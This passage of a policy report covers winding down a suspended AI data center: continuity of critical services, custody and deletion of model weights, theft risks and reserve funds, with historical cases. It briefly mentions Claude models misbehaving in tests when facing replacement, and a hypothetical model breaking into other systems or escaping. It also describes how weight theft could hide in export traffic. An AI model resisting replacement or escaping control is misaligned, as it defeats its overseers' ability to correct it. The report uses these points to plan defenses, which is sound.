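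The next day, the responsible minister, Jeremy Quin, told Parliament in *Notification of Contingent Liabilities* that this arrangement would protect public services in a way that a normal liquidation could not. The government had also agreed to cover the receiver's costs. Quin warned that customers might have to pay more so that UKCloud could keep the staff who ran their services.

The special managers first told customers that their contract terms would stay the same for the time being. About a week into November, they announced a large price increase, backdated to the first of the month. Trendall (2022), in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services as UKCloud customers hit*, reported that invoices showed a sevenfold rise, so a customer that had paid £50,000 a month now owed £350,000. Customers who didn't pay had no guarantee that even critical services would continue. This was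 reportedly because a liquidator can't legally run a company at a loss.

An NHS software supplier had already worked out that it would need three months to leave UKCloud. If the new price had lasted that long, those three months would have cost as much as 21 months under the old contract. The supplier complained that the increase contradicted the government's promise to put continuity first, and that small companies could least afford it. A compute law could avoid this by fixing the price of continued service in advance, though somebody would still have to cover the loss.

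By February 22, 2023, 120 days after the court order, all of UKCloud's cloud services had ended and its customers had moved to other suppliers, according to the official receiver's notice, *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. The last customer may have left earlier, but these customers had up to a year of warning, and many others had already left. UKCloud's case, like the Pentagon's slow move away from Anthropic, suggests that 90 days is too short for customers who haven't prepared.

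Quin (2023), in *Contingent Liabilities*, told Parliament that everyone had moved "with no unexpected disruptions to public services". But in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Andrew Forzani, the government's chief commercial officer, recalled "real challenges and business continuity issues" after a local hosting company went bust. He probably meant UKCloud, though he didn't name it and dated the failure about ten months too late. Both accounts could be true if officials expected some disruption, but it remains unclear how badly customers were affected.

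The government originally estimated that it might need to provide up to £40 million (Cabinet Office, 2024). It paid £20 million at the start and had recovered £2.5 million by April 2024. It recovered another £3 million in the year to March 2025 and expected a further £2.8 million. If that money arrives, the net cost will be about £11.7 million, the same as a year of public spending with UKCloud through the cloud catalogue. No final figure seems to be public, and the £11.7 million excludes the higher prices that customers paid and the cost of their moves.

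### Taking over a company that can still pay

The official receiver could take over UKCloud because it was insolvent. A suspended operator may be solvent, in which case the receiver could not take it over. The British government also has to arrange its promise to the receiver separately in each case. When the steel company SSUK failed in August 2025, ministers skipped the usual wait of 14 sitting days because the site needed urgent attention and Parliament was in recess, according to UK Parliament.

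The Dutch government took over DigiNotar, a company that issued digital certificates, without waiting for it to go bankrupt. The certificates allow one computer to check that another is genuine, and public bodies used them for their websites and for automatic traffic between government systems. In July 2011 an intruder created false certificates on DigiNotar's systems, including one for Google. DigiNotar had detected a break-in on June 19 but never told the government, which learned of the problem from its German counterparts on August 29.

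On Friday, September 2, the security company Fox-IT told officials that the intruder might also have compromised the certificates used by public bodies. The cabinet took over running the certificate systems that night after talking to DigiNotar's parent company, ministers explained in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a series of Dutch parliamentary papers. According to Fox-IT, DigiNotar's board gave power of attorney to an operational director who acted for the state.

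The government no longer trusted DigiNotar, but it kept the company's systems running because ministers feared that revoking tens of thousands of certificates all at once would break the automatic links between computer networks. By running the systems itself, the government could revoke certificates in stages and watch for fakes while public bodies switched to other suppliers.

Microsoft nearly disrupted this plan with a software update that would have made computers reject every DigiNotar certificate. At the government's request, it delayed the update in the Netherlands until September 13, a week later than in the rest of the world. A second letter in the Tweede Kamer series describes limited disruption when the update came. A few towns had trouble with their online services, and lawyers had already gone back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper. Critical services that had switched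 certificates either passed tests without problems or had an adequate fallback.

On September 14 the Dutch telecoms regulator revoked DigiNotar's registration to issue "qualified" certificates, a legally recognized type. DigiNotar had two weeks to withdraw the ones it had already issued and could not issue new ones. A compute regulator could write an exemption in much the same way, with a fixed end date and a ban on new work.

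The takeover was fast partly because it was small, and replacing a certificate is much easier than moving a hospital's records. DigiNotar's board also consented, which an operator fighting a suspension might refuse to do. The ministers concluded that the state needed better legal tools to intervene. A compute law would have to let the regulator appoint someone to run a site without the operator's agreement, and require the operator to hand over passwords and keys.

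### When each arrangement suits

The entries in this table are partly inferences from these cases.

| Arrangement | Time to take effect | Main cost | Typical failure | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby copy | Minutes if it is already running, hours if staff have to start it | A second set of machines and software, every year | It depends on the suspended site or the same operator | Services that can stop only for minutes |
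| Temporary exemption | None | Power, staff and inspectors for part of the site | Shared equipment, or an end date that keeps moving | A danger that engineers can isolate |
| Priority transfer | Weeks or months; up to 120 days at UKCloud | Engineers, and two sets of bills during the move | A dependency that nobody listed, or no room elsewhere | Long suspensions and revocation |
| Step-in | One night at DigiNotar; longer if the operator resists | £20 million at the start for UKCloud | Experienced staff leave, or the law gives no power to take over | An operator that is untrustworthy or can't pay |

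A standby or an exemption gives a service more time, but only a transfer ends its dependence on the suspended site. A step-in changes who runs the machines. This helps when the operator lied but the machines are safe, though it can't make a compromised system trustworthy.

Step-in also has the least predictable cost. After the household energy supplier Bulb collapsed in 2021, the British government spent £0.9 billion running it in 2021–22, according to the Public Accounts Committee (2023). Octopus Energy later took over its customers. Bulb presumably had to buy energy at crisis prices, so running a data center should cost far less. But a government that takes over a site without first agreeing how to leave may pay for much longer than it expected.

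### Services as hostages

An operator could cheaply insure itself against suspension by seeking out hospitals and ambulance services to host, though none is known to have done so for this reason. Giving away 2 MW of hosting might cost the operator as much as the rent on 1,000 GPUs, or $120,000 a day at $5 per GPU-hour. A suspension that cut off the rent on all 40,000 GPUs would cost 40 times as much per day, so the free hosting would pay for itself if it prevented about nine days of suspension a year.

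A supplier can also gain this protection by accident. In September 2011, Microsoft released an update that blocked DigiNotar certificates, but delayed it for a week in the Netherlands because Dutch public services still needed the certificates. The delay was probably the right decision, but the government had to tolerate a known security risk to keep services running that should have had a second supplier.

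One option is to ban critical services from any site that trains frontier AI, so that suspending the site would not disrupt them. However, a ban would also exclude public bodies from some of the biggest and best-equipped sites, and a smaller provider may be more likely to fail. UKCloud's customers had to leave in a hurry even though they did not share a site with an AI developer. Forzani told Parliament that large cloud companies are now so dominant that the government has limited choice.

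A narrower limit seems more sensible. The regulator could forbid a site from hosting the dispatch systems of both a county and the neighbor that takes its overflow calls.

Requiring standby copies would weaken the operator's position without forcing services to move. If dispatch can switch to another company's site in five minutes, hosting it gives the operator very little protection against suspension. A standby also helps during fires and ordinary outages, which are much more common than suspensions, so a county has reasons to want one even if no regulator ever orders a suspension. As with the rest of the plan, the regulator would have to see the standby work in a live test.

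If the critical services, including their login system, were physically separate, the regulator could shut down the other 298 MW at the example site without interrupting them. Adding this separation to an old site may require shutting down halls for weeks. The services would also still be run by an operator that may have broken the law, so separation works best when combined with a power to step in.

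Compulsory standbys look like the best of these rules, because they still work when the whole site has to stop. New sites should have physical separation too, and a complete ban on hosting seems justified only where neither is possible. Operators would still have some leverage under these rules, because a regulator could be afraid to suspend a site that serves 5,000 ordinary businesses, even if every ambulance service had a perfect standby.

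### Ambulances, hospital records and benefit payments

Ambulance dispatch at the example site needs a standby system that is already running and belongs to another company. An exemption from the suspension would be simpler, but the county may not get one if the attack has reached the shared systems. In a staged suspension, the standby could take the live calls while the exempt old system stays in reserve. The county should have a new standby ready before the exemption ends, because it will have only one system once the old one stops. Dispatchers should also practice with paper maps and radios in case both systems fail.

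A full live standby for patient records may be too expensive for some hospitals. A cheaper option is a read-only copy at another site, updated every few minutes. Doctors and nurses could look up allergies, prescriptions and test results, but would have to write new notes on paper. They couldn't do this for long, because if a hospital treats 200 patients a day and each set of notes takes 20 minutes to type up, every day on paper creates about 67 hours of typing. The regulator should therefore exempt the live system from the suspension if that is safe, and put the hospital at the front of the queue for a transfer.

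Benefit payments need a priority transfer more than a live standby, as long as the exemption covers any payment run in progress. If the new system isn't ready by the next payday, the agency's bank could repeat the previous month's payments from a stored file, and the agency could correct any errors later. If the agency pays 300,000 people and 3% of the amounts have changed, 9,000 people would get the wrong amount, but nearly everyone could still buy food. New claimants wouldn't be in the old file, so staff would have to pay them manually.

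All three services may depend on the same few engineers, who work for the suspended operator and might leave or refuse to cooperate. The regulator should have a contractor on call to run the exempt 2 MW. The contractor's engineers could operate those halls for one day each year, while the operator's staff watch, so that they have used the equipment before a suspension order is issued.

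## Preserving model weights and customer data securely

Even after every urgent service has moved, a suspended site will still hold a lot of data that somebody needs:

- Model weights are probably the developer's most valuable property. They may also be evidence, because investigators can test what the model is able to do.
- Without a checkpoint, the developer has to start its training run again from the beginning.
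- Logs show who did what, including whether anyone copied the weights before the inspectors arrived.
- Customer data, such as patient records, are often private and belong to people who had no part in the violation.
- Encryption keys are tiny, but the rest may be unreadable without them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, still only a bill, would require companies to preserve weights and operating records.

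Encryption keys are easy to overlook because a typical one is only 32 bytes long, but losing them can amount to losing the data. The freeze on deletions should therefore cover the key store first, including any program that deletes old keys on a schedule or when an account closes. Customers who manage their own keys should check that they have a copy outside the suspended site.

### Copying a model takes minutes

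Suppose the AI developer's model has two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 4 terabytes. With a common training method, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter: a 2-byte working value, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages used to calculate the next adjustment. The full checkpoint is therefore 28 terabytes, which would fit on one large disk.

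The example site's link carries 35 gigabytes a second at 70% use, so it could send the weights in about 2 minutes and the checkpoint in about 13.

A thief with access to the same link could copy the model just as quickly. The customer exports would help hide the theft, because a 4-terabyte copy would be only about 0.1% of the link's traffic on a busy day, and an alarm for unusually large transfers might never go off.

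One defense against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying 4 terabytes would take 37 days. That gives staff at a working site a reasonable chance of noticing, but a thief could finish within a 90-day suspension. The developer's idle halls don't need an outside connection, so engineers should cut it completely.

### Four ways to hold the weights

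Weights are easy to copy, so the plan mainly has to settle who holds them and who can open them. No law appears to prescribe this for a suspended facility, so these options are proposals.

| Option | Who could run the model | Main danger | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | The operator's staff, if they broke the seals | An untrustworthy operator guards the evidence | A short suspension with inspectors on site |
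| Moved to another secure site | Whoever controls that site, often the developer | The developer carries on there | A developer that did nothing wrong, or a site that thieves have broken into |
| Held by an independent custodian, with divided keys | No single party | Lost keys, or a vault that attracts spies | A long suspension caused by the model itself |
| Deleted | Nobody, if there are no other copies | Nobody can reverse it | A final ruling that no one may run the model |

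Sealing the weights in place costs the least and lets the developer resume training soon after the site reopens. But in the 90-day example, it would leave the weights with an operator that had falsified records.

A custodian would work much like software escrow, an existing service in which a third party keeps a copy of a supplier's source code in case the supplier fails. The handover might go like this:

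1. On machines with no outside link, the developer loads the checkpoint and asks the model a few hundred questions. Inspectors compare the answers with ones they recorded before the shutdown. Without this test, the developer could hand over an encrypted file of random numbers, which would look exactly like an encrypted model.
2. The developer encrypts the checkpoint with a new key. Inspectors compute the encrypted file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
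3. The custodian stores two copies in separate buildings.
4. A program splits the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The developer, the operator, the regulator, the custodian and a court each receive one.
5. Every three months, the custodian reads both copies and computes the hash again. It doesn't need the key for this, so it never sees the model.

Two shares reveal nothing about the key, so a developer and an operator working together would still need a third holder to rebuild it. Splitting the key also protects against accidental loss. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the key is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single holder and 23% if all five shares were needed to rebuild it. The real risk is higher than 0.1% because several holders may store their shares with the same software, and a single flaw could destroy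 all of those shares.

The custodian could become a target itself, because a vault with the weights of five leading developers would interest every major spy agency. No company seems to offer secure storage for frontier model weights yet. A government could run the vault, but after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, developers may not trust it to leave the models alone.

Deletion ends the risk of theft from that site, but deleting every checkpoint would waste the money spent on training. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 90-day training run on 75,000 GPUs costs $324 million. Deletion also destroys evidence and can make a fix impossible to test. If agents escaped, for example, engineers would need the model to show that it can no longer escape the same way. And a developer that still has its code and training data could train a similar model in another 90 days. The regulator should probably order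 deletion only after the developer has used up its appeals.

### Which models may leave

Suppose the regulator suspends the site because the developer's model has been breaking into other companies' systems. If the developer can copy the weights to its second site, the attacks could resume within the hour, and the suspension would have hurt everyone on the campus except the developer.

A medical research group that did nothing wrong has trained its own model on 500 of the rented GPUs. The group could lose its funding if the model's weights stay in a sealed building for 90 days.

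The order should therefore name the models that have to stay and let all others leave. It also has to cover any copies of those models that the developer keeps at other sites, and these copies should go into custody on the same day.

This rule is harder to apply if someone could move a dangerous model out under another name. An employee of the developer, for example, might have opened an ordinary cloud account and copied the weights there. Comparing hashes would catch an exact copy, but changing one number in the file changes the hash, and the operator can't see inside encrypted storage. The regulator could require customers with large files to declare what they are taking or face a fine, and check only new accounts and large GPU customers. Customers could leave if the regulator didn't object within 48 hours. Someone determined might still get the weights out, but searching everyone's data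 would delay innocent customers and invade their privacy.

Adapted models also pose a problem. If a hospital has retrained the dangerous model to read X-rays, its version may have nearly the same weights as the original, so releasing it would amount to releasing the dangerous model. The hospital could take its training images and use them to adapt a different model. It would lose time and deserve compensation, but it wouldn't have to collect the images again.

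If somebody has broken into the site to steal the weights, the regulator should want the weights moved to a safer building as soon as possible, because the move serves both aims.

### Megaupload's stranded files

The US criminal case against Megaupload shows what can happen when nobody has settled these questions in advance. On January 19, 2012, the government shut down the popular file-storage service, which it accused of copyright infringement, money laundering and racketeering. Megaupload rented 1,103 servers, holding about 25 petabytes of data, from Carpathia Hosting. Agents copied the data they wanted. Eight days after the raid, prosecutors wrote that they no longer needed the servers and that hosting companies might start deleting the contents on February 2, according to EFF's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus on Behalf of Kyle Goodwin* (2017). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF)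 is a digital rights group that represented one of Megaupload's users.

Carpathia owned the machines but couldn't read what was on them. The only thing it could do with the data was delete it, the company explained in Carpathia Hosting's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012). It was paying about $9,000 a day to keep the servers powered and connected in rented space. Four parties had taken positions on the data:

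- Megaupload wanted it for its legal defense and to return files to customers.
- The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents film studios, wanted Carpathia to keep it for possible lawsuits and not give it to anyone else.
- The EFF wanted innocent users to get their files back.
- The government didn't want the servers, but it objected to Megaupload having them.

Dawn reported that Megaupload agreed in late February to pay roughly $1 million for access to the servers, but the government objected. Prosecutors said they shared the studios' concern that the defendants might take the servers abroad or use them to restart the business (*Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order*, 2012). They had also heard that the servers might contain child pornography. These were good reasons not to give the defendants everything, just as a regulator would have good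 reasons to keep a dangerous model where it is. But prosecutors gave users no other way to retrieve their files. They pointed out that Megaupload had warned users not to keep their only copies there, and suggested that users take their claims to Carpathia or a civil court.

Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high school sports in Ohio, had a second copy of his footage on his own hard drive, but the drive crashed at about the time of the raid. Without the footage, he couldn't finish a documentary about a girls' soccer team. In April 2012 the judge ordered all sides to work out a plan together, as the EFF reported, but they never agreed on one.

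Three years later, the servers were still in storage. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015), QTS, which had bought Carpathia and now owned the servers, asked the court for permission to get rid of them. It put the cost of storage at about $5,760 a month. That November, it warned that many of the disks, which had been switched off, would probably fail. In 2017, Goodwin asked an appeals court to make the trial judge rule on his request, but the court refused, according to TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Won’t Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back*.

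Megaupload's files on other companies' servers were no better preserved. Leaseweb's *Statement on former client MegaUpload* (2013) says that the Dutch host kept 630 servers for over a year without payment and began wiping them in February 2013. Leaseweb said that nobody had asked for the data and that Megaupload hadn't answered its notice. As the fifth anniversary of the raid approached, a third host, Cogent, warned that several drives had become unreadable (TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Hard Drives Are Unreadable, Hosting Company Warns*).

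The criminal case is still unresolved. In mid-2026, New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected the latest attempt by Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, to avoid extradition, according to Complete Music Update's *Kim Dotcom extradition battle continues as New Zealand courts dismiss latest appeal* (2026). Nobody seems to have reported that users got their files back from the Carpathia servers.

The cost of storage only partly explains the deadlock. At QTS's price, storing a petabyte cost about $230 a month, so the example site's 60 petabytes would cost less than $14,000 a month. The parties might have paid that if the law had required one of them to, or if somebody had been responsible for returning the files to users. A suspension order could name a payer and a custodian on the first day, and give customers a date by which they can collect their data.

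Carpathia also had no technical means of separating Goodwin's soccer videos from pirated films. A compute operator that encrypts each customer's data with a different key could release one customer's files without exposing anyone else's. Disks would still need regular checks, because they can fail even in a sealed room.

### Theft during a shutdown

The best-known work on protecting weights is a 2024 report from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations and identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive coauthored the report.

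Later work has concentrated on the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce enough security, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its AI, and falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers AI data centers. They define SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

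A site could meet one of these levels on an ordinary day and fall below it during a suspension. This is an inference, but the reasons are fairly clear:

| What changes | How it could help a thief | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | Some are angry, and many know where the weights are | Cancel their access within the hour and change any shared passwords |
| Strangers arrive | Guards don't recognize the inspectors, contractors and movers | Issue named passes that expire daily, and let nobody be alone with the weights |
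| Equipment travels | One disk can hold a full checkpoint | Encrypt it first, send the key separately, and count the disks at both ends |
| Customers export data | A theft is hard to spot in the traffic | Cut off the machines that hold weights before the exports begin |
| Halls lose power | Cameras and alarms may go off too | Put them on a separate supply |

Key holders may also leave. When one does, the others should create a new key, re-encrypt the checkpoint, and destroy the copies encrypted with the old key, because a key share that the former employee wrote down still works after their password is canceled.

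Some secrets are in employees' heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the 2024 approach to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of it. An engineer who leaves during a suspension takes this knowledge along, even if every rack is sealed. The operator and the developer can do little to prevent this except give the engineer a good reason to stay.

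### Evidence and privacy

To make evidence hold up in court, inspectors should record the hash of each important file on the first day, with the developer and the operator watching. If either side later claims that the other changed a log, anyone can recompute its hash and compare it with the recorded one.

Inspectors probably won't copy everything, and the data they don't copy can cause disputes. Megaupload's lawyers said that servers the government hadn't copied might contain evidence in Megaupload's favor. Prosecutors replied that the lawyers had admitted they didn't know what was on those servers. A compute regulator could avoid some of these disputes by keeping the remaining data until the developer has had, say, 60 days to identify what it needs for its defense.

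Inspectors may copy other people's private information. The developer's logs could contain millions of conversations between users and its public models, and the shared login system may record when each doctor signs in. The order should specify which systems inspectors can copy, and a separate team could remove unrelated personal data before investigators see the rest. In the Megaupload case, any plans the government had for innocent users weren't public. Techdirt's *EFF Files Motion To Have Court Release Seizure Warrant In Megaupload Case* (2012) reports that the EFF asked the court to unseal the warrant papers partly to find out about them.

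Existing law gives customers some rights, though enforcing them can be slow. In the United States, Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets people who have lost property in a search ask a court to return it. Goodwin relied on this rule and still had no decision nearly five years later. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people request a copy of their personal data and, in some circumstances, have it erased. The right to erasure has an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim, so a regulator could keep evidence. The regulation also treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so a hospital could be in legal trouble if its records became unreadable during a suspension.

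A compute law could help by setting deadlines. For example, the custodian might have 10 days to give customers a copy of their own data, and a judge might have 30 days to settle any dispute about it.

### Proving that data are gone

Some data will eventually have to be erased, such as a customer's old files after a successful move or weights that a court has ordered the developer to destroy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the main American guidance on erasing data, SP 800-88. The current version, from September 2025, replaced one from 2014. Private companies can follow it voluntarily, but a compute license could make it compulsory.

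The July 2025 public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three levels of erasure. To "clear" a disk, staff typically overwrite it using ordinary commands, which stops simple attempts at recovery but can miss spare areas on flash drives. To "purge" it, they use stronger techniques that should prevent recovery even by an advanced laboratory and may leave the disk reusable. To "destroy" it, they might melt or burn it. The draft advises against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because modern disks store so much data in a small space.

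Cryptographic erasure is one way to purge a disk. It destroys the encryption key but leaves the encrypted data in place. It typically takes a fraction of a second, and it may be the only practical method for cloud storage, where customers have no direct access to the disks. It also works when several customers share a disk, as long as each has a separate key.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against using this method if anyone stored sensitive data on the disk before turning on encryption, because the old data may still be readable. A surviving copy of the key, perhaps in a backup, could also make the data readable again. This makes it harder to delete weights held by a custodian. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, at least three holders have to destroy theirs, and everyone has to trust that they kept no copies. NIST's notice accompanying the final version, *Guidelines for Media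 Sanitization* (2025), says the guidance now clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

NIST refers readers to outside standards for the detailed techniques, mainly IEEE 2883. IEEE's guidance on cloud and virtual storage was still in development when SNIA, a storage industry group, described it in *Storage Security Shake Up*. A compute regulator might therefore have to write some of its own rules for the general cloud.

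After an erasure, the draft recommends checking that the process finished without errors and then deciding whether it was good enough for that kind of data. Staff should also complete a certificate with the disk's serial number, the method, the tool, and the name of the person who checked the result. These certificates can show that the operator erased every disk on a list, but not that the list was complete. An order to delete weights should therefore require the developer to declare every copy under oath, with heavy penalties for leaving one out.

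### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the value of old models to users and researchers. Anthropic also reports that some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and says that models might have interests of their own, though it calls this speculative. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

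Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the first model to be fully retired under its model deprecation commitments. The company kept the model available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The weights shouldn't take much space. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 retired versions. If each had two trillion parameters, which is probably too many for the older ones, their weights would take up 80 terabytes and fit on three large disks.

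The promise is voluntary and has two gaps. It doesn't clearly protect a half-trained model that nobody has used yet, which is what the developer at the example site would most want to save. It also lasts only as long as the company, and a long suspension could bankrupt a developer. A law could fill both gaps by requiring all weights and checkpoints to be kept in custody until the case is over, even if the developer goes bankrupt first. The disks would cost very little, but somebody would have to pay the guards, inspectors and key holders for as long as the case lasted.

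## Paying for the wind-down and keeping the staff

Suspending a site stops most of its revenue, but the engineers, the landlord and the power company still expect payment. If nobody has set money aside, the customers will probably be asked to pay, and they can't easily refuse because their data are in the building.

### 2e2's customers had a day to decide

The British IT company 2e2 had 2,000 employees and £395 million in revenue in 2011 but had taken on too much debt, according to ChannelBiz's *Grim Outlook For 2e2 As Administrators Appointed* (2013). It went into administration in late January 2013. On February 6, the administrators, from FTI Consulting, dismissed 627 people and kept a small group to look after the data centers, according to The Register's *Stricken 2e2 sacks 627, winds down, retains a few data centre caretakers* (2013).

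The next day, data center customers learned they would have to pay to keep the servers on. The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013) put the cost at £960,000 for February 6 to 15. The 20 largest customers were to pay £40,000 each and the others £4,000 plus tax. Customers had until 5 p.m. on February 8 to commit. The administrators said that without the money they would cease all operations "without any managed wind-down".

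Twenty payments of £40,000 make £800,000, so only 40 smaller customers would have had to pay to bring the total to £960,000. But 2e2 still had several hundred customers a week later, so the administrators either expected most of the smaller ones to refuse or were asking for more than they needed.

The published costs don't add up either. ChannelBiz's *2e2 Admins Ask Customers To Cough Up* (2013) lists £253,336 for staff, £163,643 for operations, and £33,255 for rent, property taxes and utilities. It also lists administrators' fees and central expenses, printed as "£150,00", which is apparently £150,000. These items come to about £600,000, leaving £360,000 unexplained. Digital Health's *2e2 customers to stump up £1m* (2013) gives a different total, £940,000. Customers had a day to decide, so they had little chance of checking these figures.

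The money would also have paid for only ten days, but the administrators thought returning everyone's data could take 16 weeks. At the same daily rate, 16 weeks would have cost about £10.8 million.

A buyer appeared on February 15, the last of the ten days. The investor Peter Dubens took over the data centers and hired the telecoms company Daisy, which he chaired, to run them, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). Daisy promised to keep all 150 data center staff. By then 2e2 had lost its largest data center customer, an NHS trust, and its third largest, the Atomic Weapons Establishment. A suspended site couldn't count on a similar rescue, because a buyer would need the regulator's permission before running anything.

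### A formula for the reserve

An operator can estimate how much to set aside with a simple formula:

Reserve = monthly cost × number of months × (1 + margin)

Suppose the example site has to keep its 20 MW general cloud running for 90 days without revenue. The table uses a GPU rent of $6.53 an hour, which Parekh gave as the market rate in early December 2026. The other prices and staff numbers are assumptions.

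| Cost | Basis | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 14,400 MWh at $80 | $1.2 million |
| Staff | 120 people at $17,500 | $2.1 million |
| Building and equipment leases | 20,000 kilowatts at $120 | $2.4 million |
| Software licenses, network links and repairs | Lump sum | $0.8 million |
| Guards and inspectors | Lump sum | $0.7 million |
| Customer support | 50 engineers at $20,000 | $1.0 million |
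| Double running at receiving providers | 15,000 GPUs for a week, and a $3 million copy of the general cloud for a month, spread over three months | $6.5 million |
| Total | | $14.7 million |

Three months at $14.7 million a month, plus a 25% margin of $11 million, comes to about $55 million. Once double running has ended, the margin would pay for another 40 days of running the site, more than enough to reach the 120 days that UKCloud's closure took.

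Power is a small part of the total. Keeping 20 MW on for 90 days uses 43,200 MWh, which costs about $3.5 million at $80 per MWh. If the price doubled, the reserve would need only about $4 million more. Rent, property taxes and utilities together made up less than 4% of what 2e2's administrators asked for.

GPU prices matter much more. Replacing all 40,000 rented GPUs would cost $2.4 million a day at $2.50 an hour, but $6.3 million at $6.53. A reserve still based on the lower price would be $10 million too small for the one week of overlap in the table. The operator should therefore update the reserve every quarter, as the model plan requires for its other money figures.

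The estimate might still be too low. 2e2's data centers added about 2 MW to Daisy's capacity, according to Comms Business' *Daisy contracted to manage 2e2 data centre business*, so the administrators wanted about £48,000 per megawatt per day. At that rate, 20 MW would cost £86 million over 90 days. Small sites probably cost more per megawatt, but a regulator should ask an operator with a much lower figure to explain it.

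The table also leaves out the operator's largest bills. At the same $120 per kilowatt, rent on the other 280 MW would be $33.6 million a month. Interest on a $1 billion loan at 11% would add about $9 million a month. The utility may also charge for unused capacity. Under rules that Ohio approved in 2025, data centers of at least 25 MW must pay for most of the capacity they reserve even if they use less, according to Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*. If the wind-down reserve had to cover all of this, most of the money would go to landlords and lenders, and little to the people moving the hospital's workloads. A compute law could make those creditors wait for payment until the transition period ends, though they would probably charge more for that risk.

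### ICANN's emergency operator

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, has a working system for taking over a failed service. It contracts with companies called registries, which run domain endings such as .desi. If a registry stops working, every website and email address that uses its endings could eventually stop working too.

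ICANN requires domain registries to deposit copies of their registration data with an outside party, so that someone else can rebuild the service. A draft of ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2025) requires deposits to start within 14 days of a domain ending going live. ICANN also has standing contracts with three emergency operators, in Canada, China and Britain. ICANN's *Registry Operators* lists the five functions they take over, including directing traffic to registered names and keeping up the data deposits. They don't take over extras such as web hosting. A compute regulator could similarly pay a contractor to run ambulance dispatch but not online shops.

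ICANN can call in an emergency operator if a function fails badly enough, if the registry asks, or if ICANN ends the registry's contract. Under ICANN's (2019) contract with the Canadian operator, an activation order is void if the operator doesn't respond within an hour. Emergency operators should test their readiness at least once a year, according to ICANN's *SSR2 Implementation Documentation*.

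To pay for all this, ICANN required registries to provide a "continued operations instrument", which was either cash held by a third party or a bank's letter of credit (a promise to pay on demand). According to ICANN's *Continued Operations Instrument (COI) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the instrument had to cover the cost of the five functions for at least three years and stay in force for six. ICANN could draw on it by giving written notice, without first having to win a dispute with a failing company.

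In 2011 ICANN said that no registry needed more than $300,000. The consultancy FairWinds Partners (2011) warned that this amount could be dangerously low if a large registry failed. The warning remains largely untested because few registries have needed rescuing. The first was .wed, whose operator went out of business in 2017 (Domain Incite, *CIRA replaces CORE as emergency backup registry*). The second was .desi, which had nearly 1,900 names when its operator asked to hand it over in October 2023 (ICANN, *DESI to be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program*, 2023).

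In a message to the group working on its new rules, ICANN (2023) counted only these two events. ICANN drew on the registry's instrument for one and paid for the other from its own budget, because that one came after the six years had passed. According to ICANN's *Plan to eliminate the Continued Operations Instrument in subsequent rounds* (2023), managing almost 2,000 instruments had become a burden for both sides. For new registries, ICANN decided to drop the instrument and cover failures in the first six years from application fees, which it didn't expect to have to raise. Some contracts still include the instrument, such as the .web contract that ICANN (2026) published in July.

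One shared fund was evidently more practical than 2,000 separate ones when failures were rare and cheap. That may not be true of compute, where a single wind-down could cost $55 million and far fewer operators would share the cost.

Under ICANN's new *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), a registry gets its service back after it shows that it can run the service again and pays the reasonable costs of the emergency. If it can't show this, ICANN may end the contract. A compute law could copy both rules almost word for word.

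### Nuclear decommissioning funds

Companies that hold US reactor licenses must set aside far more. A binding Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 50.75, requires them to show that they will have the money to decommission the plant, which means removing enough radioactive material for the license to end. The rule sets a minimum amount by formula. For a large pressurized water reactor, the most common US type, it is $105 million in 1986 dollars. Companies adjust this each year for labor, energy and waste burial costs, so it now comes to several hundred million dollars.

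A company can deposit the whole amount at the start, build up a fund over the plant's life, or use a letter of credit, insurance or a guarantee. Any fund must be outside the company's control, and the company has to report on the money at least every two years. It can spend 3% of the minimum on planning, another 20% after it has closed the plant and filed a plan, and the rest only after it has submitted a detailed cost estimate for the site.

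A compute law could borrow the outside trustee and the formula that follows prices. It could also release the money in stages, for example by paying the operator as each group of customers finishes moving.

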